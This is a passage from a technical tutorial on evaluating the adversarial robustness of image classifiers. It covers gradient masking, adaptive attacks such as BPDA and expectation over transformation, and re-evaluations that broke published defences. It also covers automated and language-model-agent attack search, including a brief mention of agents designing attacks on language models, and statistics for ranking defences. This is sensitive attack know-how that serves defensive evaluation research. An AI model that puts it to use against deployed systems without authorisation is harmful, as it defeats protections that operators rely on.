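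The indicators describe how a gradient attack behaved, so they can miss a failure in which the attack converges normally but to the wrong point. With imbalanced gradients, for example, the attack has a usable gradient, its loss levels off, and it succeeds when the perturbation size is unlimited. It could therefore pass all six checks and still fail to find adversarial examples within the allowed perturbation size.

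Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead test an attack on a problem with a known answer. They modify the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists for each image:

1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
2. Choose many points near a test image, and at least one more within the budget.
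3. Train a new two-class final layer that gives the nearby points one label and the extra point the other.
4. Run the attack under test on the new network.

An evaluator can test an attack on a new network built to have a known adversarial example near the original image. If the attack finds no adversarial example, it has missed one that exists. Training the network to separate the planted example from more nearby points makes that example harder to find by chance. The evaluator should also try random sampling, because passing the test is little evidence that an attack works if random guesses succeed just as often.

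Carlini and colleagues had earlier recommended trying new attacks on deliberately broken models. The test with planted adversarial examples has the advantage of keeping nearly all of the defence, including most components that might mask the gradients. Zimmermann and colleagues applied it to 13 published defences. For 11 of them, the original evaluation failed the test, while stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed it.

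An attack must pass this test to be trusted, but passing doesn't prove that it works on the original classifier. The new final layer has two classes and its own loss surface, so its planted example may be easier to find than the real ones. Replacing the original final layer may also remove a fault that would have hindered the attack, such as very large logits. If an attack fails the test, the evaluator can't use the result to correct the robustness score. For example, an attack may find 60% of the planted examples, but this doesn't show how many real ones it missed, because the real ones may be easier or harder to find. The evaluator has to repair the attack and run the whole evaluation again.

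### Masked gradients in recent work

The old numerical failures still occur. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked two-class classifiers of ballot images and found zero gradients in two kinds of network. On a third kind, the success of APGD did not rise steadily with ε. The models often gave one class a probability of exactly 1, and the paper traced the problem to limited floating-point precision. The standard DLR loss can't help because it needs at least three logits and these models have only two, so the paper used a modified version.

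Spiking neural networks have the same problem by design. Their neurons send a spike when their input passes a threshold, and otherwise send nothing. The derivative of this step is zero almost everywhere, so training uses a smooth substitute called a surrogate gradient. Attacks need a surrogate too, and their success depends on which one the evaluator picks. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that the usual choice, reusing the one from training, can give a false sense of security. Its evaluation uses several surrogate gradients on each image and counts a success with any of them. But each of its main PGD attacks took only ten steps, so an evaluator would still have to check that they had converged.

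Some spiking networks are trained using fixed random connections instead of passing errors backwards through the whole network. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) found that attacks using the local gradients from this training could be ineffective, and computed the attack's gradients through a separate substitute network instead.

These findings make surprising robustness in spiking networks hard to interpret. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports that one undefended type of spiking network was about as robust as several leading defences. It attributes this to sparse gradients, in which most entries are zero, and cites theory that links sparser gradients to lower vulnerability. But a surrogate gradient full of zeros could also cause the attack to miss adversarial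 examples that still exist. Robustness without any defence is therefore a reason to run long gradient-free attacks and try other surrogate gradients before accepting the paper's explanation.

Researchers also use the warning signs to argue that a model is *not* masking its gradients. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of a spiking object detector, argues this because white-box attacks had a large effect and transfer attacks had almost none. White-box attacks are expected to do better when gradients aren't masked, but a transfer attack can also fail because its substitute model was a poor match. The paper left the full AutoAttack ensemble and query-based attacks to future work, though query-based attacks would have tested the claim more directly.

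Tests can also overestimate the robustness of conventional defences. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness testing, cites work that traces overestimates for TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, to gradient masking that appears under some training settings. It also cites a study of defences that clean images with a diffusion model, which removes noise in many small steps. Existing attack code computed the wrong gradients through those steps, so the attacks looked weaker than they should have. The survey finds no single procedure that covers deterministic models, randomised models, and newer systems that combine several kinds of input or act as agents.

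## Designing an attack for the particular defence

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model, whereas an adaptive attack targets one defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker designs after the developers have settled every detail of the defence. The attacker uses knowledge of how the defence works and is limited only by the threat model. If the developers later change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack.

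A fixed ensemble such as AutoAttack runs its attacks on the defended model without modifying it. Suppose a defence rounds every logit to one decimal place. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so APGD and FAB have no useful gradient to follow. That leaves only Square Attack, which is usually much weaker. An adaptive attacker would remove the rounding, run APGD on the remaining network and then test the resulting images on the full defence. Rounding rarely changes which class has the highest score, so most of the images would still fool it.

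### Thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020

Developers' own adaptive attacks are often too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), notes that almost no defences were tested with an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked 13 recent defences and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below what its developers had claimed.

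All 13 defences had appeared at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. Each illustrated a particular idea, and where two defences seemed likely to fail in the same way, Tramèr and colleagues took only one. They reported on every defence they had initially selected, so they did not leave out any that withstood attack. But the sample was not random, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all defences from those years would have failed.

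Most of the 13 defences turned out to add no robustness over a baseline model, although the aim was not to reduce every model's accuracy to 0%. The multi-network defence described earlier was one of the 13, and its accuracy under attack fell from 48.4% to 0%. The developers of 12 defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the developers of the other did not reply.

The new attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers and used only known techniques. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an older defence without changing it to suit the new one. The table lists six recurring problems, with the number of defences that illustrate each.

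| Problem in the original evaluation | What the new attack did | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| The attack left out part of the defence or added unnecessary loss terms | Attacked the whole defence, or something close to it | 7 |
| The attack tried to deal with every component at once | Targeted the one or two components that mattered | 6 |
| The objective was hard to optimise | Switched to an easier one, such as a targeted loss | 6 |
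| A higher loss did not mean a stronger attack | Used a loss that tracked success | 5 |
| The optimiser or its settings did not suit the loss | Used more steps, more restarts or a gradient-free method | 5 |
| Adversarial training used a weak attack | Attacked the trained model with a stronger one | 3 |

No problem affected more than seven of the 13 defences, so fixing any single one would have left many of the evaluations unreliable.

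ME-Net, which uses matrix estimation to clean up images before classifying them, is an example of the last problem. Its developers reported 52.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. Croce and Hein measured 26.3% on 1,000 images, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network, which uses adversarial training alone. The networks also differ in other ways, but the combination clearly did not give the improvement over adversarial training that its developers had claimed.

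### How to attack an unfamiliar defence

To find which component hinders the attack, the evaluator reads the paper and the code, then disables one component at a time and runs a short PGD attack on each reduced model. If accuracy under attack falls sharply without a certain component, that component may provide real robustness or may only mask the gradient. To tell which, the evaluator runs the adversarial images from the reduced model through the full defence. If they still cause errors, the full defence is vulnerable to images that the original attack missed.

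Some components can't be removed. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) keeps the real component when computing the output but replaces it with a smooth function when computing the gradient. For a component that removes noise, the replacement is often the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. This works when the component's output is close to its input. For example, if a defence rounds pixel values to multiples of 16, BPDA with the identity function computes the gradient at the rounded image and uses it as the gradient for the original image.

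**Choose an objective that matches the final decision.** Many defences include a detector that rejects suspicious images, so an attack has to change the label and also get past the detector. Let $m$ be the classifier's margin, which is positive when the label is wrong, and let $d$ be a detector score that is positive when the detector accepts the image. An obvious objective is $m + d$. But an image with $m = 10$ and $d = -2$ scores 8 and gets rejected, while one with $m = 1$ and $d = 1$ scores only 2 and succeeds. Even a perfect optimiser would choose the wrong image. The objective

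$$\min(m, d)$$

gives −2 and 1 instead, and it is positive exactly when the attack succeeds.

In a feature-matching attack, the attacker picks an ordinary photograph from another class and changes the test image until both produce similar activations at an inner layer of the network. The attack does not use the detector's score, but a detector that relies on this layer receives features typical of an ordinary image. Tramèr and colleagues found this effective against many defences that detect adversarial examples.

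To check that the loss tracks success, the evaluator saves the loss and the final decision for a few thousand images from different stages of the attack. With $\min(m, d)$, the loss should be above zero for every success and at or below zero for every failure. Cross-entropy has no such threshold, so some overlap between the losses of successes and failures is normal. But if many of the images with the highest loss still get the right label, the evaluator should change the objective before spending more computation on the attack.

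Once the evaluator has a better gradient and objective, they repeat the standard attacks (PGD, APGD and at least one gradient-free attack), again trying several step sizes and restarts. They must count every success on the original defence, because an image that fools only the altered copy does not show that the original is vulnerable.

Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with an attack as close as possible to plain gradient descent and adding complexity only when that fails, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack failed.

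### Averaging over a defence's randomness

A randomised classifier draws some random quantity $r$, such as noise or a resizing factor, each time it runs. The attacker wants an image that fools it on most draws. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore averages the gradient over $n$ independent draws:

$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}_r\left[L(f_r(x), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x), y).$$

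The error in this average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In the earlier example, where the gradient from a single draw had the right sign 63% of the time, averaging 20 draws raises this to 93%, and averaging 100 raises it above 99.9%. But every step then takes 20 or 100 times as much computation.

Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step on both versions of ME-Net and on En5RN, another randomised defence from 2019. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 for these models and for the three JEM models used earlier to illustrate transfer attacks.

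| Model | Originally reported | APGD, cross-entropy | FAB | AutoAttack for randomised models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En5RN | 51.48% | 48.81% | Not run | 45.56% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 52.8% | 30.1% | Not run | 26.3% |
| ME-Net alone | 40.8% | 21.5% | Not run | 18.2% |
| JEM-0 | 19.8% | 7.19% | 66.48% | 6.36% |
| JEM-1 | 41.8% | 9.15% | 62.71% | 8.15% |
| JEM-10 | 47.6% | 11.69% | 63.07% | 9.92% |

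ME-Net lost more than half of its reported accuracy in both versions, but En5RN lost only about 6 points, so a randomised defence doesn't always collapse when the attack accounts for the randomness.

FAB probably did so badly on the JEM models partly because its images end up on or just past the decision boundary. Suppose an adversarial image has a margin of 0.01 and the randomness adds normally distributed noise to the margin, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The classifier then gets the image wrong only 51% of the time. If the attack uses the rest of its budget to raise the margin to 1, the classifier gets it wrong 98% of the time. An image on the boundary therefore shows where errors begin, but not how often the classifier would fail against an attacker who went further.

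Croce and Hein did not average gradients for the JEM models because randomness had so little influence on them, yet FAB left accuracy more than 50 points higher than APGD did. Noise may not be the only reason, since FAB probably also failed to reach the boundary on some images. If it had put every image exactly on the boundary and the classifier had guessed between two labels, accuracy would have been about 46%, half the clean accuracy, but it was above 50%.

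### The dispute over the multi-resolution self-ensemble

The defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) shows how much the results of AutoAttack and an adaptive attack can differ, and that adaptive attacks can also give wrong results. The defence is a classifier designed to resist attacks without adversarial training. It copies each CIFAR image at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, enlarges the copies to full size and stacks them into one input with 12 channels. It also adds random noise, shifts the copies by up to 3 pixels and slightly changes their contrast and colour.

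The classifier then takes a separate prediction from many of the network's layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that when an attack makes the full network classify a dog as a car, predictions from the intermediate layers are still mostly "dog". The classifier combines the layers' predictions using CrossMax, a rule that limits the influence of any single layer. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest remaining score across the layers from every layer's score for that class. The output for each class is the median of the resulting scores across layers or, in the released code, the third-highest.

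The table shows the median version applied to three layers and two classes. An attack has made the third layer give "dog" a very high score. The second subtraction changes nothing here, because the highest remaining score for each class is already zero.

| | Cat | Dog | Cat after subtraction | Dog after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 |
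| Average | 3 | 8.3 | | |
| Median | | | 0 | −1 |

Averaging the logits gives "dog", while CrossMax gives "cat". CrossMax's output for "dog" depends only on layer 2, so an attacker learns little about the other layers from its gradient. As the image changes, the median can come from a different layer, which can change the gradient abruptly.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Adding some adversarial training raised these to 78% and 51%, about 5 and 9 points above the best published results. Attacks on the model also tended to produce images that looked like the target class to a person. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesised that a model with this property will usually be robust.

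Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and attacked 100 images from each dataset. Two existing checks suggested masked gradients. The loss surface was full of spikes, which mostly disappeared when they fixed the random draw, and the original attack passed only 60% of tests with planted adversarial examples. They then built their own attack step by step.

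| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy with CrossMax replaced by an average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging, further tuning of the steps and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
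| Best of this attack and an adapted APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Replacing CrossMax with an average in a copy of the defence made the largest difference on both datasets after the switch from AutoAttack to long PGD runs on CIFAR-100. Adversarial images made using this copy also fooled the full defence, so the adversarial examples already existed and CrossMax had made them harder to find. The adapted APGD also used this copy. It lowered its perturbation budget from 3ε to 2ε and then to ε, which let it search more widely before returning to the allowed set. In a separate test on 32 images, averaging more gradients per step helped up to about 100, five times the number in AutoAttack's version for randomised models.

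The attack takes up to 400 steps and computes 100 gradients per step, so one run can require 40,000 gradient computations per image. This may be why the test used only 100 images. With so few images, the 95% margin of error is about ±6 points at 11% accuracy, but the 51-point drop on CIFAR-10 is far too large to be chance.

The first version of this re-evaluation wrongly reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran up to 20 rounds of PGD and measured each round's change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. When Fort reproduced the error, the total change reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three. After 20 rounds, it could have reached 160/255. Two members of the original team acknowledged the mistake in December 2024,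 and the figures in the table come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now save the final images to disk and use a separate program to test them on the original defence, which helps catch this kind of bug.

Fort also ran attacks that stayed within the budget and reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. This is consistent with the corrected 13.6%, because Fort attacked a stronger model that combined all 54 layers of its network, and the result is only an upper bound. Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger models or the adversarially trained ones because nobody had released them. Their result therefore refutes the AutoAttack figures for the models they trained, but it doesn't give the accuracy of every version of the defence.

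Fort's other argument concerns the threat model. At a lecture, he showed the audience two images, one of a house and one of the sea, that had been altered within the 8/255 budget and fooled his model. Given a few classes to choose from, most people picked the same wrong labels as the model, "road" and "mountain". If an allowed change alters what an image shows, counting the new label as an error understates robustness. But two images and a short list of answers can't show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their adversarial changes looked meaningful to people and others did not. To settle the question, researchers would need to show a random sample of the adversarial images to people who don't know the model's answer.

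### Purifying images with a diffusion model

Purification defences try to remove the adversarial change before the image reaches an ordinary classifier. DiffPure, a well-known example, adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) says that DiffPure's developers reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but that later work found such gains to be overestimates.

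In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) questioned the usual tests because researchers had often designed the attacks for adversarially trained models. Purification is harder to attack because the process is random and computing the full gradient requires backpropagating through dozens of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. Evaluators had therefore used approximate gradients.

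*ADBM* (2024) instead computed the full gradient with gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the rest. It used this in a PGD attack with many steps and many averaged gradients. Under this attack, four DiffPure configurations kept between 41% and 46% accuracy. They differed in the sampling method and in whether they used 10 or 100 denoising steps. This evaluation was separate from the original one, so the attack may not explain all of the difference from 70.64%. Still, AutoAttack's settings for randomised models were probably much too weak for this defence.

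### Automating the search for an adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated part of the work by having a program search through combinations of known techniques:

1. Try removing each layer that can be removed, and try BPDA wherever it applies. Keep the altered copy on which a standard APGD attack works best.
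2. Try many combinations of attack, loss and settings on a small sample of images, and keep the best quarter.
3. Double the sample, test the remaining combinations again and keep the best quarter. Repeat until one is left or the sample includes every image.
4. Remove the images that this attack breaks, and search for another attack on the rest.

If the search starts with 64 combinations on 100 images, it tests 16 on 200 images and then 4 on 400. This takes 11,200 attacks on single images, compared with 25,600 for testing all 64 on 400 images.

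Yao and colleagues compared the program with AutoAttack on 24 models. On 10 of them, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples. On the other 14, it was about as strong and typically twice as fast. They had given AutoAttack BPDA for defences with non-differentiable parts, which made the comparison fairer. But the program can only combine techniques already in its library, and Yao and colleagues say that experts still have to invent new ones.

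Language-model agents can also write new code. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these agents could break 51 implementations of published defences, along with 24 simplified versions from a course. For each defence, the agent received the code and 1,000 images and had to return altered images within a set budget. The benchmark counts an attack as successful if it brings accuracy below half the clean accuracy.

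The agent had to run the defence on an image, make the defence differentiable, attack it with FGSM and then extend the attack to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the published code in that version of the paper, the agent completed these four tasks on 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences, respectively. Much of the difficulty was therefore ordinary programming. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. Masked gradients were also a serious obstacle, and the agent never found the right fix when the gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction.

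The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports higher success rates. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the teaching examples and 30% of the published implementations, and an ensemble of agents broke 87% and 37%. Developers have released much more capable models since then, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

It is hard to tell from the success rates how many robustness claims are false. For example, if a model has 90% clean accuracy and a claimed robust accuracy of 65%, an attack that reduces its accuracy to 46% would not count as breaking it, even though the claim would be false. Some of the implementations may also be simplified or poorly tuned, so breaking one doesn't always refute the original paper. The models might also have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, though giving the agent the attack paper did not noticeably help in the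 first version's tests.

Researchers have also used agents to design attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents developed attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods, mostly by improving on known ideas. *ARMOR* (Lee, Korgialas and colleagues, 2026) used agents to tune and blend three image attacks, and reported better transfer between networks. One of the three attacks moves pixels instead of slightly changing their values, and the system chooses its output partly by visual similarity to the original. An evaluator would therefore have to check that the images fit the ℓ∞ budget before counting them against an ℓ∞ claim.

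### When the result depends on the evaluator's skill

Yao and colleagues point out that designing an adaptive attack by hand takes a lot of work and that the attack is limited by the expert's knowledge. Two evaluators can therefore get very different accuracies for the same model. Comparing defences is harder still, because each needs a different attack. If an expert spends three weeks attacking one defence and an afternoon attacking another, the second may score higher for that reason alone.

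A successful attack still counts against a claim about one defence. *AutoAdvExBench* points out that security depends on the strongest attack, whatever method it uses, so a single valid adversarial image lowers the upper bound on true robust accuracy. An evaluator may even tune the attack on the test images, because tuning can't create errors that a deterministic model doesn't make. Tuning a defence on those images, by contrast, could inflate its score.

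An unsuccessful adaptive attack is much harder to interpret than a successful one, because its value as evidence depends on how good the attack was. The evaluator should therefore report what they changed in the defence, which objectives they tried, how much computation they used and which attacks failed. They should publish the AutoAttack result alongside the adaptive one, so that readers can compare defences under the same test and see how much further the adaptive attack lowered each score.

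## Ranking defences and judging what agreement between attacks shows

An evaluator who has run several attacks on several defences can rank the defences by measured robust accuracy under each attack. These rankings may differ. If they match, they may be correct, or the attacks may all have failed on the same models.

### Kendall's rank correlation

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, measures how closely two rankings of the same models agree. It compares the models two at a time. A pair is concordant if the same model is ahead in both rankings, and discordant if a different one is. For $n$ models with $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

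$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

The denominator is the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and rankings that agree and disagree on equal numbers of pairs give 0. A pair with a tie in either ranking counts as neither concordant nor discordant.

The table gives Croce and Hein's results for six CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255. Zhang and Wang's model, which is different from Wang and Zhang's, uses feature scattering, one of the four defences with strongly imbalanced gradients.

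| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | FAB, targeted | APGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 61.74% | 66.63% | 60.12% | 59.54% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
| Rice and colleagues | 57.00% | 61.37% | 53.83% | 53.43% | 53.42% | 58% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Zhang and Wang | 64.42% | 59.12% | 38.48% | 37.29% | 36.64% | 60.6% |
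| Wang and Zhang | 69.62% | 66.77% | 29.10% | 29.73% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| **τ with AutoAttack** | −0.6 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | | 0.2 |

The six models form 15 pairs. Cross-entropy APGD and AutoAttack rank only three of these pairs in the same order, those among the models by Carmon, Rice and Mądry. The other 12 are discordant, so τ = (3 − 12)/15 = −0.6. Square Attack has ten concordant pairs and five discordant ones, so its τ is 0.33. Four of its five discordant pairs involve Wang and Zhang's model.

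The two perfect correlations are weak evidence that the ranking is correct. AutoAttack includes both attacks, so its ranking will nearly always resemble that of its strongest member. A τ of 1 shows that targeted APGD accounted for most of AutoAttack's result on these six models.

The correlation also depends on which models are included. Chan and colleagues' model has 0.26% accuracy under AutoAttack but 58.13% under FAB, which ranks it second under FAB, just behind Carmon's. Adding it to the six models lowers FAB's τ from 1 to 0.62. Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 models at this budget, and their results give the following correlations over all 300 pairs of models.

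| Ranking | τ with AutoAttack, 25 models |
|---|---|
| APGD, targeted DLR | 0.98 |
| FAB, targeted | 0.84 |
| Original papers | 0.36 |
| Square Attack | 0.27 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 0.23 |

τ weights every pair of models equally. Targeted APGD has three discordant pairs, and the two models in each are less than a point apart under AutoAttack. Swapping two such models changes τ as much as swapping Carmon's model with a broken model next to it in the list. An evaluator who reports τ should therefore also list the discordant pairs and the gap between the models in each.

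### When agreement is informative

The next table adds two models, one by Hendrycks and colleagues and one by Engstrom and colleagues. It shows how many points higher each model's accuracy was under each single attack than under AutoAttack.

| Model | AutoAttack | APGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | FAB, targeted | APGD, targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 59.53% | +2.21 | +7.10 | +0.59 | +0.01 |
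| Hendrycks | 54.92% | +2.31 | +7.07 | +0.35 | +0.02 |
| Rice | 53.42% | +3.58 | +7.95 | +0.41 | +0.01 |
| Engstrom | 49.25% | +2.47 | +8.87 | +0.56 | +0.07 |
| Mądry | 44.04% | +0.71 | +9.06 | +0.71 | +0.24 |
| Zhang and Wang | 36.64% | +27.78 | +22.48 | +1.84 | +0.65 |
| Wang and Zhang | 26.93% | +42.69 | +39.84 | +2.17 | +2.80 |
| Pang | 0.00% | +89.48 | +35.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first five models rank in the same order under all four attacks. Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. Clean accuracy doesn't explain the agreement either, because it correlates with AutoAttack's order at only 0.2. The attacks also work differently, since Square Attack uses no gradients and FAB looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the model misclassify it.

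Square Attack gets this order right although it overstates every one of the five by at least 7 points. To see why, let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the true robust accuracies of two models and $O_A$ and $O_B$ the amounts by which an attack overstates them. The measured gap is

$$(R_A - R_B) + (O_A - O_B).$$

The ranking is right as long as the overestimates differ by less than the true accuracies do. Measured against AutoAttack, Square Attack's overestimates for the five models range from 7.07 to 9.06 points, so they nearly cancel when the models are compared. All five models use some form of adversarial training, and an attack tends to overstate the robustness of similar defences by similar amounts. Weak attacks can therefore rank similar models quite well.

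Defences with similar robust accuracy can still be misranked. Cross-entropy APGD overstates Rice's model by 1.27 points more than Hendrycks's, which shrinks Hendrycks's lead from 1.50 points to 0.23. The original papers report the opposite order, with 58% for Rice's model and 57.4% for Hendrycks's.

### When agreement misleads

Excluding Pang's model leaves five of the six models in the first table. The original papers' results rank them, from first to last, as Wang and Zhang, Carmon, Zhang and Wang, Rice, and Mądry. Cross-entropy APGD gives the same ranking except that it swaps Carmon's model with Zhang and Wang's, so nine of the ten pairs are concordant and τ is 0.8. Despite this agreement, both rankings place Wang and Zhang's model first, while AutoAttack places it last.

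The same thing happens across all 25 models. The papers' figures correlate with cross-entropy APGD at 0.75, but neither ranking correlates with AutoAttack above 0.36. An evaluator who doubted a published ranking and checked it with cross-entropy APGD would usually have been reassured.

A significance test on τ wouldn't have helped. Only five of the 120 possible orders of five models give a τ of 0.8 or more with a given ranking, so a random order would match this closely about 4% of the time. The test would correctly show that the two rankings are related, but they are related because, as Croce and Hein point out, most papers relied on PGD or weaker versions of it, and PGD normally uses the cross-entropy loss. The attacks used in the papers and in the check therefore missed many of the same adversarial examples.

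Attacks can also fail together without sharing a loss or a gradient. Under Square Attack, Wang and Zhang's model ranks first among the same five, 0.14 points ahead of Carmon's. It also has the highest clean accuracy of the five. Square Attack is weak on most CIFAR-10 models and leaves many images unbroken, so models with higher clean accuracy tend to have higher accuracy under the attack. Of all 25 models, Chan's has the highest accuracy under Square Attack, at 71.43%, and the highest clean accuracy, but AutoAttack broke it almost completely. An evaluator can check for this problem by computing τ between each attack's ranking and the ranking by clean accuracy. A high value means the attack may have added little information.

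### How much a second attack adds

Suppose an attack puts a pair of models in the wrong order 10% of the time, and that before any test each model is equally likely to be the more robust one. After one attack favours model A, the probability that A really is more robust is 90%. If three attacks favour A and their errors are independent, the probability is

$$\frac{0.9^3}{0.9^3 + 0.1^3} \approx 99.9\%.$$

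If the three attacks always fail together, it stays at 90%, however many more of them the evaluator runs.

Real attacks fall in between. The six versions of PGD that all left Atzmon's model at about 79% amounted to a single test, because they followed the same vanishing gradient. FAB and targeted DLR avoid that problem, but both follow gradients of the logits, so they can fail together on a network whose gradients are unreliable, as they did on the k-winners-take-all model.

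Counting the ways the attacks could fail is therefore more useful than counting the attacks. Before trusting a ranking, the evaluator can ask what fault in the leading model would have made every attack on the list fail. If the fault is very large logits, the next attack needs a loss that doesn't depend on their scale. If it is useless gradients, the next attack should be a long gradient-free one.

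### What proves an order

Attacks alone can't prove that one defended model is more robust than another, because they give only upper bounds on robust accuracy. Proving this requires a lower bound for the first model that is above an upper bound for the second.

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, for example, one of the nine models that Croce and Hein tested has a verified lower bound of 93.32%. The highest AutoAttack accuracy among the other eight is 92.83%, so the certified model is more robust than all of them on those test images. The margin is only 49 images out of 10,000, but no future attack can reverse the result. In the original papers, the certified model was behind Atzmon's, with 96.38% against 97.35%. The comparison gives no lower bounds for the other eight models, so their order among themselves remains unproven.

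In the first table, only the bottom place on CIFAR-10 is proven. Pang's model has an upper bound of 0%, so no other model can be less robust at that budget, though another could tie with it.

Scionis and colleagues propose rejecting a candidate if its curve after 4,000 passes is below an established defence's curve after 12,000. This shortcut seems to need no lower bound. In their example, at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a model by Maini and colleagues has 36.0% accuracy after 4,000 passes, and one by Gowal and colleagues has 66.7% after 12,000. Scionis and colleagues conclude that Maini's model is less robust at every perturbation size.

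Extra passes can't raise the candidate's score, but the established model's curve is also only an upper bound, and its true curve could be lower than the candidate's. For that to happen in this example, the attacks would have to overstate the accuracy of Gowal's model by more than 30 points. This is unlikely for a public model with 66.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the rule doesn't exclude it. Suppose an evaluator in 2020 had used cross-entropy APGD, with Wang and Zhang's model as the established defence and Carmon's as the candidate. Carmon's model scores 61.74% and Wang and Zhang's scores 69.62%, so the evaluator would have rejected Carmon's model even though it is the better one.

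A short run can refute a claim about the candidate alone. If its developers claim at least 60% accuracy under attack and the run reduces its accuracy to 36%, the claim is false regardless of how other models perform. When comparing the candidate with the established model, the evaluator would do better to use the 8,000 saved passes on the established model, since an error in that model's result is what would make rejecting the candidate wrong. Some of those passes should go to attacks outside the ensemble, because the ensemble uses only gradient-based attacks.

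### Sampling error and close models

A ranking also depends on which images the evaluator happened to test. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ random images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Near 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images and 0.5 points for 10,000. If two models are tested on separate samples, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times larger, or about 2.2 and 0.7 points.

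Testing both models on the same images usually gives a more precise comparison. An image that both models resist, or that both fail on, says nothing about which is better. Let $b$ be the number of images on which only model A resists the attacks and $c$ the number on which only B does. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}.$$

A value of $z$ beyond about ±2 would be unusual if the models were equally good. For small counts, an exact calculation treats each of the $b + c$ images as a coin toss.

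Suppose that A resists on 520 of 1,000 images and B on 500. The 2-point gap can mean quite different things.

| Design | Only A resists | Only B resists | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same images, models fail on similar ones | 30 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Same images, models fail on different ones | 110 | 90 | 1.4 |
| Separate images | | | 0.9 |

Only the first result is good evidence that A would also lead on new images. Readers can't work out $b$ and $c$ from the two percentages, so papers that compare close models should publish the outcome for each image. Readers can still tell from the percentages that a gap of fewer than six images isn't significant at the usual 5% level, however many images the evaluator tested. Even if every image on which the models differ favours A, a lead of five images has a probability of 6% under the coin-toss model, and a lead of six has 3%.

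A ranking can pass this test and still be wrong, because the test takes the attack's results as given. Under cross-entropy APGD, Wang and Zhang's model classifies 788 more of the 10,000 images correctly than Carmon's. Given their accuracies, the two models' results can differ on at most 6,864 images, so $z$ is at least 9.5. That lead is far too large to be chance, but a better attack reversed it.

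### Eight defences under eleven attacks

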